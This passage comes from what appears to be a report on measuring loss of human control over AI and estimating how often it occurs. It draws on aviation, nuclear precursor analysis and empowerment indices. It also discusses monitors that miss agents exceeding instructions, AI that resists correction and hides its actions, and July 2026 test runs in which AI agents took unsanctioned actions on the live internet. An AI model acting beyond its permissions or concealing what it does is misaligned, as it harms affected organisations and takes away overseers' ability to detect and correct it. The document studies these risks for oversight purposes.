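But the ranking of the two cases is fragile:

| Assumption | Grid crisis | Lending decline | Larger loss |
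|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 | 5.0 | Decline |
| Count only the first 10 years | 1.2 | 1.0 | Crisis |
| Discount future years by 3% a year | 1.2 | 2.6 | Decline |
| Discount future years by 10% a year | 1.1 | 1.0 | Crisis |
| Count only shortfalls below 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | Crisis |
| Control would have drifted down to 0.8 over 50 years anyway | 1.2 | 2.5 | Decline |
| Give the grid five times the weight of lending | 6.0 | 5.0 | Crisis |
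| Square each year's shortfall | 0.7 | 0.5 | Crisis |

The crisis is the larger loss over any horizon shorter than 12 years. With no horizon at all, every permanent loss is infinite, so a permanent fall of 0.01 would outweigh any temporary crisis. Discounting avoids this. At 3% a year, a permanent fall of 0.1 adds up to less than 3.5 control-years. But the usual reason for discounting money is that people can invest it, and they can't invest this year's control to have more of it later. Someone who can't choose her doctor in 2060 has arguably lost as much as someone who can't choose in 2030.

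The modeller also has to guess how long a loss will last. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove the loss is permanent. The same observed loss may be temporary in one place and permanent in another, depending on what means of recovery remain. Suppose control falls by 0.1, with a 70% chance of recovery after 10 years and a 30% chance that the loss lasts the full 100-year horizon. The expected loss is 0.1 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100) = 3.7 control-years, of which 3.0 come from the less likely outcome.

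### Choosing a baseline

A loss of control can be measured against at least three reasonable baselines: the control people had before, the control they would have had without AI, and a minimum that everyone should have.

Oberman's disempowerment index uses a version of the first. This works well for a saver and her adviser over a year. Over 50 years it becomes odd, because it compares people's options in 2076 with those of 2026 and leaves out any choices that became possible in between.

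The best baseline for measuring the loss AI caused is the control people would have had without AI, but nobody can observe it. In the table, using this baseline halves the lending decline. A minimum standard is easier to defend in public, and the law already provides one for some decisions, such as a right to have a person reconsider a refusal. But people could lose all the control they had above the minimum without the model recording any loss.

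The formula also lets later gains cancel earlier losses. If control over the grid rose to 0.95 for 24 years after the crisis, the gain of 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 would offset the loss. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can count only shortfalls. Heitzig and Potham lean toward a similar approach. One of their conditions for adding up power over time is that an extra final period in which everyone has unlimited power leaves the total unchanged.

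### An uncalibrated scale

All this arithmetic assumes that a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 is as bad as a fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a 0-to-1 scale for human agency, with 0 meaning no meaningful agency and 1 meaning strong, effective influence. They say it is not calibrated, so, like IST's levels, it gives only a ranking. It also doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can contest. The scale is useful for stating an argument, but multiplying it by years doesn't give a meaningful total.

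Surveys could, in principle, calibrate such a scale. Health economists ask people how many years of life they would give up to avoid an illness. A similar question is whether people would rather lose all say over their medical treatment for one year or half their say for two. If most people strongly preferred the second, large shortfalls should count more than proportionally, as in the last row of the table. Surveys could also provide weights for domains, for example by asking people to trade control over their savings against control over their working hours. However, people might not know how they would feel after years without control, and some would get used to it.

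Without surveys, analysts have to choose the weights themselves. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) assigned a weight to each severity level of autonomous vehicle incidents. It rated 96% of the incidents as negligible or minor and only three as substantial, and gave those three a weight of 10 each. The weighted data suggested an upward trend, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.078). With so few serious incidents, the result could depend heavily on the weight of 10, and the paper acknowledges that the weighted analysis has limited power to discriminate.

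### Counting disempowered people

Development economists have faced a similar problem for longer. In *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2012) devised a survey, initially for a US government food programme, to measure how much say women have in farming. Interviewers question women and men in the same households. *What empowerment indicators are important for food consumption for women?* lists the index's five equally weighted domains: decisions about farm production, access to resources, control over income, leadership in the community, and use of time.

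The domains contain ten indicators. For example, a woman who belongs to at least one economic or social group gets 0.10 for that indicator. According to *Women’s empowerment in agriculture and productivity change*, her total is between 0 and 1, and she counts as empowered at 0.80 or more, a cutoff that Alkire and colleagues chose by judgement.

The method for turning these scores into one number comes from Sabina Alkire and James Foster. IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, defines the disempowerment index as

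M₀ = H × A

where H is the share of people who are disempowered and A is the average share of the weighted indicators that those people lack. If 40% are disempowered and they lack 50% of the indicators on average, M₀ is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

A similar survey for AI could use indicators such as whether people can get a human to reconsider a refused loan or can choose a doctor without an AI system's approval. The size of the loss would then be the change in M₀ multiplied by the number of people and the number of years. Suppose that in a population of a million, M₀ rises from 0.12 to 0.20 for five years. The loss is 0.08 × 1,000,000 × 5, or 400,000 control-years. This calculation has a baseline, a duration and something interviewers can observe, and most measures of control lack at least one of these.

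M₀ also treats gains and losses better than a plain average, because it ignores surpluses among people above the cutoff. If a company's executives gain control that its drivers lose, the executives' gains don't offset the drivers' losses. Researchers can break M₀ down by indicator to see whether a rise comes from lending or from health care.

Under its cutoff, however, a person can lack 20% of the indicators and still add nothing to M₀. If she then loses one more with a weight of 0.10, her counted shortfall jumps from 0 to 0.30. An AI version with the same cutoff could treat someone as fully empowered after she had lost all influence over her local government, if that influence had a weight of 0.20 or less.

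Multiplying H by A also hides how widely the loss is spread. M₀ is 0.20 both when 80% of people lack a quarter of the indicators and when 20% lack all of them. The second situation seems much worse, so H and A should always appear next to M₀.

A high overall score can hide large losses among part of a population. *Adapting the Women's empowerment in agriculture index to specific country context* treats a population as empowered when 1 − M₀ is above 0.80. If 39% of women lacked half the indicators, the score would be 0.805, and the population would still count as empowered. The full index adds a comparison between women and men in the same household, but gives it a weight of only 10%. If 1 − M₀ is 0.80, halving the comparison score from 0.70 to 0.35 lowers the full index from 0.79 to about 0.76. A measure meant to detect power moving from many people to a few would need to give inequality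 far more weight.

Yes-or-no indicators also miss gradual changes. Someone who used to influence ten decisions and now influences two may still answer "yes" when asked whether she has any influence. *Do tradeoffs among dimensions of women's empowerment and nutrition outcomes exist?* used the underlying counts for its detailed analysis because they vary more than the yes-or-no indicators.

### Scoring control by its weakest part

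Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, takes a different approach to combining indicators. The paper proposes a Control Quality Score for military AI agents, which is the lowest of six measures, each from 0 to 1:

- how well the agent's interpretation of an order matches what the operator meant
- how much a correction changes the agent's behaviour
- how closely the agent's beliefs match the operator's assessment
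- how much of its budget for irreversible actions remains
- how recently the operator confirmed the agent's state
- what share of a group of agents still responds and behaves consistently

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander increases monitoring, and between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions.

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, three of them believe it, and one then only partly obeys an order to ignore the supposed target. The last column gives the average of the same six measures for comparison:

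| Time | Event | Lowest measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Everything works | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 23 minutes | Three drones accept false data | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 28 minutes | One drone partly ignores a correction | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 33 minutes | The commander resets that drone's beliefs | 0.71 | 0.87 |

At 23 minutes, three of the eight drones were treating a nonexistent target as real. The average of the measures would still have rated the mission as normal, but the lowest measure triggered an alert. This is a good reason to use the minimum in a system where any one failure can make an operator's orders useless.

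The overall score is the lowest of the six measures, so it doesn't capture the compound effect when two fall together. Sahoo claims that it did, but at 28 minutes the score would have been 0.58 even if the other five measures had been perfect. Taking the minimum also makes sense only if 0.5 is about equally bad on every measure, and here it isn't. The framework issues an alert about the budget for irreversible actions only when less than 30% remains, yet an agent that has used half its budget gets an overall score of at most 0.5, which restricts it to reversible actions.

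If the score drops at each time in the table and holds until the next reading, the total loss is about 5.6 control-minutes by the time the drones recover at 45 minutes. This is easy to calculate because the computer logs the score continuously. Comparing those minutes with a year of lost control over lending would still require domain weights.

### When one domain can make up for another

An average lets a high score in one domain fully offset a low one elsewhere, while a minimum allows no offsetting. A geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is in between:

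| Control in two domains | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Letting a gain in control in one domain offset a loss in another seems reasonable when the same person has control in both and would willingly trade some of one for some of the other. A patient might accept a smaller choice of clinics if she could choose her appointment times. Offsetting is much less reasonable across different people. A delivery company's drivers, for example, get nothing from the company's greater control over its deliveries.

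Averaging across domains is also a mistake when people need control in one domain to regain it in others. Citizens who have lost their influence over courts and elections can't easily restore their other rights, so a wide choice of shops shouldn't offset that loss. A modeller could group domains that people would trade off against each other, average the scores within each group, and use the lowest average as the index. If control averaged 0.8 for shopping and travel and 0.4 for elections and courts, the index would be 0.4.

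Any formula can hide a failure if readers see only the result. *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (2026) averages four components, including whether a system can reliably undo its actions, and warns that individual failures must stay visible because high scores on some components can offset a low score on another. It also gives full marks for recovery to cases that needed none. If 90 of 100 cases needed no recovery and recovery failed in five of the other ten, the recovery component would be 95%, although recovery worked in only half the cases that needed it.

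*ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a test for AI coding agents, handles this better. Its main output is a full scorecard, and its assessment of control covers five aspects, including whether people can interrupt the agent and take over from it. Its summary score combines control with the quality of the agent's process. With equal weights, an agent with a perfect quality score and a control score of 0.2 would get 0.6, the same as one that scored 0.6 on both. A risk model should keep good results out of the control index altogether, since they can improve while control declines.

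### Delegation that people choose

A fall in the index is not necessarily a loss. If it were, someone who hires an accountant would have lost control over her taxes. Sharma and colleagues also reject treating every fall as a loss for conversations with AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

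The loss could be measured by counting only the control that people couldn't take back. Suppose a saver lets an AI system manage her investments, and her control index falls from 0.9 to 0.4. If she could return to 0.85 within a month, her loss is 0.05 rather than 0.5. Over ten years, that adds up to 0.5 control-years rather than 5. If her skills fade until she could return only to 0.6, her loss rises to 0.3, even though she delegates as much as before.

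One objection is that free choices can add up to a loss for everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki note that acts of delegation may each be reasonable but together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. If nearly all of a bank's customers choose an AI adviser, the bank may dismiss its human advisers. The last customer who wanted to talk to a person then loses that option without having delegated anything. A measure of what people could take back handles this case fairly well, because it records a loss for her and for any other customer who could no longer return to a human adviser. A measure based on consent would miss the other customers' loss, since they agreed to use AI.

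A harder case is someone who deliberately gives up the option to change his mind. A gambler might ask every casino in the country to ban him for five years. If his control over gambling fell from 0.9 to 0, the method would record a loss of 4.5 control-years. But the ban makes him more likely to achieve what he wants, so by Chin and colleagues' definition he has probably gained control. An exemption for commitments that people make with full understanding seems right, but it would have to be narrow. Otherwise, the method would record no loss when an AI system persuaded people to sign away their right to leave.

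## Why these measures do not yet give frequencies

A catastrophe model needs the size of each loss and λ, the expected number of such losses per year. Control-years could provide the first. Stix and colleagues report that a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate something similar to λ, the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios, but they give no likelihoods for the scenarios whose losses they estimate.

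Estimating λ from experience takes six things:

- A bounded event, with a beginning, an end and a rule for what qualifies.
- A count of those events.
- An exposure, meaning the number of flights, people or organisations to which the event could have happened.
- An observation period, during which someone would have recorded the event.
- Reasonably stable conditions, so that the past resembles the years the model is about.
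- A link from the event to harm.

### Loss of control in flight

Aviation meets all six for one kind of loss of control, in which a crew can no longer keep a flying aircraft on its intended path. In 2004, Wilborn and Foster proposed quantitative criteria for it based on five envelopes, each a set of limits on related quantities such as the aircraft's angle to the airflow, its bank and its speed. They counted a flight as a loss of control if it went outside three or more envelopes. Flight recorders log these quantities, so two analysts with the same data should reach the same conclusion.

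In the latest published count, the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. The only other year without one was 2020. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers only larger jets and averages over ten years, because single years vary too much. It gives 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights for third-generation jets and zero for fourth-generation jets, whose flight computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits.

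These statistics use a simpler rule than the five envelopes. IATA counts an event only if someone dies or the aircraft suffers major damage, and a panel then assigns the accident to a category. If a crew loses control but recovers in time, IATA doesn't count the event. The count therefore omits some dangerous flights, but every event in it did harm.

The zero also depends on how the panel classifies accidents. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts five of the year's 51 accidents under "Other End State", which is mostly for cases with too little information to classify. These five, which include the Air India crash of June 2025, account for 279 of the year's 394 deaths on board. If all five were losses of control, the rate would be 0.13 per million flights. That is unlikely, since Airbus attributes the Air India crash to a loss of engine thrust, though the investigation continues.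 But some cases may never be reclassified, because only 63% of the accidents from 2019 to 2023 have a published final report.

Conditions in aviation also change. Bromfield and Landry, in *Loss of Control In Flight*, report that fatal accidents of all kinds on commercial jets fell from 11 per million departures in 1960 to under 0.3 in 2015, so a rate from 1960 would be far too high for today. They also ask whether it is time to redefine loss of control. Aviation researchers could still calculate rates under a new definition because they can recount the same accidents.

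### The four measures against the same list

| Requirement | Loss of control in flight | Share of decisions without oversight | Reversibility | Concentration of power | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded event | An accident in a set category | None, because the share drifts | Only when people have to take a function back | A coup or a rule change, but not a slow shift | A conversation, but not a slow loss of options |
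| Count | 0 in 2025 | Nothing to count | Hospital shutdowns, none from losing AI | Past coups, all of which relied on people | About 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion potential |
| Exposure | 38.7 million flights | All consequential decisions, mostly unrecorded | Delegated functions, which nobody lists | Organisations, most with unknown decisive coalitions | 1.5 million conversations, from an unknown number of people |
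| Observation period | Decades | Snapshots | Weeks or months | None for AI | One week |
| Stable conditions | Roughly, within a decade | No, AI adds new decisions | No, skills fade between tests | No, one more AI seat can change who decides | No, models and users change |
| Link to harm | Part of the definition | Weak, since delegation can help | Only if an interruption does harm or nobody else can judge the AI | Depends on who gains power and how they use it | Mostly potential harm |

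The measure of individual power comes closest to a rate. The Claude.ai study reports 76 severe conversations per 100,000, but "severe" refers to potential harm. For reversibility, the harm to hospital patients was real, but the ransomware records give a rate of attacks on computers, not of losing access to AI.

How much the last row matters depends on whether loss of control is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues describe both positions. The more common one treats loss of control as a hazardous state that may lead to harm. A hospital that can't overrule its AI for a year suffers a loss only if the AI makes a serious mistake in that year, so the modeller also needs the probability of harm once control is lost. On the other view, being unable to control the AI is already a loss, whatever happens next. The modeller then doesn't need the second probability, but the other five requirements become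 harder to meet because the modeller has to detect the loss of control directly instead of waiting for visible damage.

### What four quiet years rule out

If nobody has yet lost control of an AI system in the strict sense used by the *International AI Safety Report*, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, the rate can't be very high. Statisticians can calculate an upper limit for it.

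If events arrive independently at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

This is the 95% upper bound. At any higher rate, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance.

| Years without an event | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 4 | 0.75 a year |
| 10 | 0.30 a year |
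| 30 | 0.10 a year |
| 300 | 0.01 a year |

Four years without an event therefore rule out only rates above 0.75 a year, or one event every 16 months. They barely distinguish between the rates people argue about. The chance of four years without an event is 37% if events happen once in 4 years on average and 82% if they happen once in 20. Ruling out a rate of one event per century would take 300 years without an event.

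The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, and getting one requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the four years began. Two standard assumptions, a flat prior and the Jeffreys prior, give average rates of 0.25 and 0.125 a year from the same record.

Aviation gets much tighter bounds because each flight is a separate test. For 2025, the bound is 3 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or about one in 13 million. But one year is too short to show that fourth-generation jets are safer than third-generation ones. Fourth-generation jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, 59% of the 35.2 million that Airbus counts. With no accidents, their upper bound is 0.14 per million flights, more than twice the third generation's rate of 0.06. Showing that they are safer takes at least 50 million flights without an accident, and Airbus can do this because it has ten years of such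 flights.

Applying the same method to AI by watching many companies at once gives a better bound for each company, but not for the whole group. If 1,000 companies each go four years without losing control, the bound is 0.00075 per company per year. Multiplying by 1,000 companies gives 0.75 a year again. If the companies all use the same model, they also aren't separate tests, because they could all go years without losing control and then all fail in the same week.

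The assumption of a steady rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Suppose the use of AI agents doubles every year, so exposure over four years is 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. The record covers 15 units, and the bound is 3 / 15 = 0.2 events per unit. But next year has 16 units, so the clean record is compatible with up to 3.2 events in that year, over four times the 3 / 4 = 0.75 events per year that a steady rate would give. If newer systems are also riskier per unit, the past record gives no bound.

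Whether the years count as free of loss-of-control incidents also depends on the definition. Under the EU Code's wording, the deleted database alone would count as one. Such smaller incidents may still provide evidence about larger ones, which is a reason to collect them.

### Trends and thresholds

The speed at which a share rises is not a frequency of events. Suppose that the share of a bank's lending decisions without effective oversight rises from 20% to 30% in five years. The increase averages 2 percentage points a year. Although this is a yearly figure, it measures how fast oversight is shrinking, not how many times anything went wrong.

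Combining the share with the number of decisions and the error rate gives a frequency. If the bank makes a million decisions a year and its AI is wrong in 2% of them, about 4,000 wrong decisions a year go unchecked at a share of 20%, and 6,000 at 30%. This frequency is linked to harm, but it counts wrong loan decisions rather than losses of control, and the two can move in opposite directions. If a better model halves the error rate while the share rises from 20% to 30%, unchecked mistakes fall from 4,000 to 3,000 even though people oversee fewer decisions. The share seems to belong in a risk model as part of the exposure, because it determines how many decisions an AI error can affect without anyone checking.

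The other way to turn a trend into an event is to count each time a control index falls below a threshold. This has a practical difficulty and a deeper one. The practical difficulty is that measurements are noisy. If the yearly readings are 0.62, 0.59, 0.61, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.57 and the threshold is 0.60, the index falls below it three times, so a single slow decline would enter the model as three catastrophes in six years. A modeller can fix this by requiring the index to stay below 0.60 for some time.

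It is harder to justify the threshold of 0.60. A good threshold marks a point where something changes besides the measured value. For example, a wing stalls beyond a certain angle to the airflow, and the aircraft then responds differently to its controls. The fourth AI seat on the seven-member licensing board is such a threshold, because the remaining people can no longer approve a licence by themselves. No comparable point is known for the share of decisions or for the number of options a person has.

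The same problem affects what Sienicki and Sienicki call the capability–control gap, the difference between AI systems' consequential capabilities and people's capacity to constrain those systems. They point out that neither quantity has an agreed scale. A widening gap may be harmless if the safeguards still have enough margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. They conclude that the gap provides neither a universal safety threshold nor a probability of catastrophe.

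### Losses that can happen only once

Even if a loss of control is permanent and so can't recur, one could still calculate a rate by observing enough separate cases. Each person dies only once, but life insurers have accurate mortality rates because they observe millions of people. Similarly, if thousands of towns had each handed their planning decisions to AI, and some could never take them back, one could calculate a rate per town.

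Humanity as a whole can be permanently disempowered only once, so we can't count repeated cases to get a frequency. We can still talk about the probability that it happens by a certain date, or in a given year if it hasn't happened yet.

The difference changes the estimated loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people's control in some domain permanently falls by 0.5. Over a century, the chance that this happens is 63%, and the expected loss is about 18 control-years. An ordinary event model would let the loss recur, giving an average of one event per century and an expected loss of 25 control-years. In some simulated centuries, control would fall by 0.5 three times, which exceeds the total control people had at the start.

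Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They consider it highly unlikely that society would never encounter such a trigger. They may well be right, but we can infer almost nothing about an event's frequency from the claim that it will happen eventually. An event with a constant 10% chance each year becomes 99% likely within 44 years, while one with a constant 0.01% chance takes about 46,000 years. If better safeguards halved the chance every year, starting from 1%, the total probability would never reach 2%.

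### When lost control hides itself

Airliner crashes do not go unnoticed, because people with no connection to the flight can see the wreck. Where investigation reports are missing, only the cause of the crash is in doubt.

A loss of control over AI can make that loss harder to detect. Reviewers' skills may fade, staff who can't keep up with an agent's logs may have another AI system summarise them, and an AI system that resists correction may also conceal what it does. The recorded number of incidents could therefore fall while the true number rises. If an organisation has 10 serious incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, it records 8. If it later has 20 in a year and detects 30%, it records 6, and its managers might mistake the drop for an improvement.

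When no events have been recorded, poor detection also raises the upper bound on their rate. If people would have noticed each event with probability d, the bound after T years is 3 / (d × T) instead of 3 / T. With d at 40% and T at four years, it rises from 0.75 to about 1.9 events a year. Tests with planted errors can estimate d for ordinary mistakes, but testers can't safely plant a real loss of control. If the event disables the monitoring, d is close to zero, and a record without events rules out almost nothing. Extinction is the extreme case, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it.

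### The dispute over probabilistic risk assessment

Frequencies can also be estimated without counting many accidents. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which multiplies the rate of an event that could cause an accident by the probability that each safeguard fails. If a pump breaks once in ten years and two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 accidents per year, or one in 100,000 years.

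Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that probabilistic risk assessment can work for AI if assessors change it. Assessors using their framework go systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and ways of acting on the world, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues explicitly don't seek the precise probabilities that an insurer gets from claims data.

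They also concede many of the objections to the traditional method. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers divide a power grid into generators and transformers. An AI system can also fail in new ways that no diagram includes. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Barrett and colleagues go further, using a systems-safety method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls each process, and looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. They mainly argue that harm can occur even when every component does what its designers intended. Suppose a bank's lending model is as accurate as promised, its reviewers follow their instructions,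 and its managers set a reasonable-looking target for cases per hour. If that target leaves reviewers only ten seconds per file, nobody controls the outcome. Because no part has failed, an analyst can't estimate the chance of this harm by multiplying the failure probabilities of the parts.

Even where components do fail, multiplying their failure rates can badly underestimate the accident rate. In the pump example, suppose the two safeguards share a weakness, so that the second fails half the time when the first has failed. The accident rate is then 50 times what multiplication gives. Shared weaknesses are a serious concern for AI because a company might use the same model to write code, review it and monitor the result.

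The remaining disagreement is about whether numerical estimates are useful without failure data. Barrett and colleagues cite the work of Wisakanto and colleagues among papers arguing that classic methods don't fit, and they include new forms of PRA among the proposed replacements. The best argument for the estimates is that people who decide whether to deploy a system already act on some belief about its risk, and writing down an estimate at least lets others challenge it. But the bands are wide. A scenario with a yearly chance between 1% and 10% and a cost between $10 billion and $100 billion has an expected cost anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion a year. Someone also has to choose the band, and without a count of failures they must rely on indirect evidence such as near misses or expert judgement.

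Aviation shows that the systems-safety objection doesn't rule out frequencies altogether. Airbus's loss-of-control category excludes accidents due mainly to a failed system or component. Belcastro and Foster found in *Aircraft Loss-of-Control Accident Analysis* that loss-of-control accidents more often result from a combination of factors than from a single one. Component-failure probabilities would be a poor guide to such accidents, but there is still a published accident rate because people count both the accidents and the flights. For AI, component-failure probabilities are a doubtful basis for estimating frequencies, and there aren't enough events to estimate them by counting.

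PRA is probably most defensible for bounded scenarios, such as an AI agent shutting down a payment system, where engineers can test at least some of the steps. It is much less useful for gradual disempowerment, which has no initiating event from which to start the calculation. STPA doesn't yet solve this problem. Barrett and colleagues say that their analysis covers a simple control system and doesn't fully address systems with no single controller, and a whole economy is surely such a system.

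### What a model can do without frequencies

A model without λ can't produce an average annual loss or an exceedance curve. It can still compare scenarios by size, assuming each one happens. Bank regulators do this in stress tests, where they specify a severe recession and ask whether each bank would survive it, without claiming to know how likely the recession is.

It can also compare options. Suppose a hospital chain relies on one AI supplier for diagnosis. For about the same money, it could hire a second supplier or have its doctors practise without AI every month. Here are invented losses, in weeks of normal output:

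| Scenario | No change | Second supplier | Monthly practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier fails | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| All suppliers fail together | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| The AI gets worse and nobody notices for months | 6 | 6 | 3 |

In every scenario, monthly practice beats making no change, so that comparison requires no frequencies. Choosing between practice and a second supplier requires only the ratios of the frequencies. The second supplier saves 3 weeks more when one supplier fails (rate a), while practice saves 6 weeks more in a joint failure (rate b) and 3 more when the AI gets worse (rate c). The second supplier is therefore better only when a is greater than 2b + c. The managers may be able to judge whether single failures are that much more common without knowing whether any of the three scenarios happens once in five years or once in fifty.

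Finally, a model can calculate how frequent a loss would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. If a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would prevent a loss of $500 million, it pays for itself when the loss would otherwise happen more often than once in 250 years. Four years without a loss can't exclude a rate almost 190 times as high as that, so they are not a reason to reject the safeguard. Two experts who estimate that the loss would happen once in 20 years and once in 200 years disagree by a factor of ten, but both estimates justify buying the safeguard.

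## What near misses and expert forecasts can supply

When accidents are too rare to count, engineers can instead estimate how close each near miss came to disaster, and experts can state a probability directly.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how close incidents at power reactors came to damaging the core, which holds the fuel. The NRC calls an incident a precursor if it belongs to a chain of events that could end in core damage and the chance of that damage was high enough.

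The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations the agency uses. One is for events that could start an accident, such as a storm that cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. Analysts estimate the chance of core damage given the event and whatever equipment was out of action at the time.

A hypothetical nuclear plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, operators have a 5% chance of not restoring power in time to prevent core damage. If the failures are independent, a storm that cuts off grid power has a 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 chance of leading to core damage, or 1 in 50,000. If one generator is already under repair when the storm hits, the chance is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, which makes core damage 50 times as likely.

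The other calculation is for safeguards that were broken while nothing else went wrong. Suppose one generator was out of action for 90 days at a plant that loses grid power once every 50 years. The chance of losing grid power in those 90 days was about 0.5%, and the broken generator raised the chance that a power loss would damage the core by nearly 1 in 1,000. It therefore added about 5 in a million to the probability of core damage.

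The threshold for a precursor is generally 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000, the NRC calls the precursor significant and reports it to Congress.

NRC staff received 165 event reports in 2024, according to the agency's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). They screened out 141, analysed the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection. One of the ten was a loss of grid power at a Texas reactor, which had a 4 in a million chance of causing core damage.

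Adding up these probabilities gives an expected number of accidents, and dividing that by the reactors' combined years of operation gives a rate. For example, ten incidents that each had a 1% chance of becoming an accident add up to 0.1 expected accidents. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 produced an estimate of 0.0023 severe core damage events per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that is about one every four years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 14 times lower, partly because plants had become more reliable and had added safeguards.

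A few incidents usually account for most of the total risk. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the risk. Counting incidents would have given each of those two the same weight as each of the other 72.

The sum also has limits as an estimate of accident frequency. In its report on 2017, the NRC says that comparing its yearly index of precursor risk with predicted core damage frequencies was "widely deemed to be inappropriate". The index counts a long-lasting fault in every year it existed. For example, if staff discover in June 2011 a fault that dates from September 2007, the index includes its full probability in the totals for 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2011. This helps the NRC follow the risk from old faults, but the index doesn't estimate how many accidents to expect in a year.

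### The missing term for AI

The calculation can be written as

rate = Σ pᵢ / exposure

where pᵢ is the probability that incident i would have ended in severe damage. AI companies and testers have begun to publish incidents, and in tests they also know the exposure. Nobody has a defensible pᵢ for a severe loss of control.

Suppose there are ten serious AI incidents in a year. The expected number of severe losses depends entirely on the missing term:

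| Chance that each incident becomes a severe loss | Expected severe losses that year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00001 |

One could object that the NRC also started with crude models. Sattison describes generic diagrams for only two reactor designs that covered four kinds of initiating event. AI researchers could draw a similar diagram. It might show an agent exceeding its instructions, a monitor missing this 20% of the time, staff then failing to contain the agent 10% of the time, and 1% of uncontained cases becoming irreversible. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 5,000 chance that an agent exceeding its instructions leads to an irreversible outcome.

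Researchers could test the monitor and the staff, much as they test reviewers with planted errors. But the final 1% would be a guess, and a guess ten times larger would make the answer ten times larger. Even the NRC's early analysts could estimate failure probabilities from equipment that had failed, and they knew what core damage was and roughly how it happens.

Nuclear analysts also had better records. US law already required plants to report failures of safety functions, and the NRC had inspectors at every site, so incidents were hard to hide. The first study found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports. Sattison lists what a precursor programme needs, including consistent screening rules, mature risk models, and ways to overcome companies' fear of repercussions and their wish to protect commercial secrets. An AI programme could adopt the screening and reporting rules now, but the risk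 models will be harder to develop.

### The 2026 agent incidents

Several AI agents took unauthorised actions against real organisations during tests in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

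The testers ran seven models under unusual conditions, deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the developers' cyber safety filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The technical paper, quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. In other attempts that month, models sometimes compromised outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which covers reports from two testing organisations.

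Models acted without permission in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Sampling error would give a range of about 5% to 15% if the runs were independent and alike, but the results differed sharply by model. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs, and the remaining five models never acted without permission. If each of the seven models had about 17 runs, Mythos 5 did so in roughly half of its own. Testing Mythos 5 more often would have raised the overall rate even if every model behaved the same way as before.

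The rate also applies only to agents told to solve a hacking challenge, with internet access and no cyber filters. Most uses of AI agents are tasks like editing a spreadsheet with the filters on, so it would be wrong to multiply 8.2% by the number of times people use agents in a year. The rate for ordinary use is probably far lower, but the test doesn't measure how much lower. Testers are also more likely to detect such behaviour, because they search their logs for it and most users don't.

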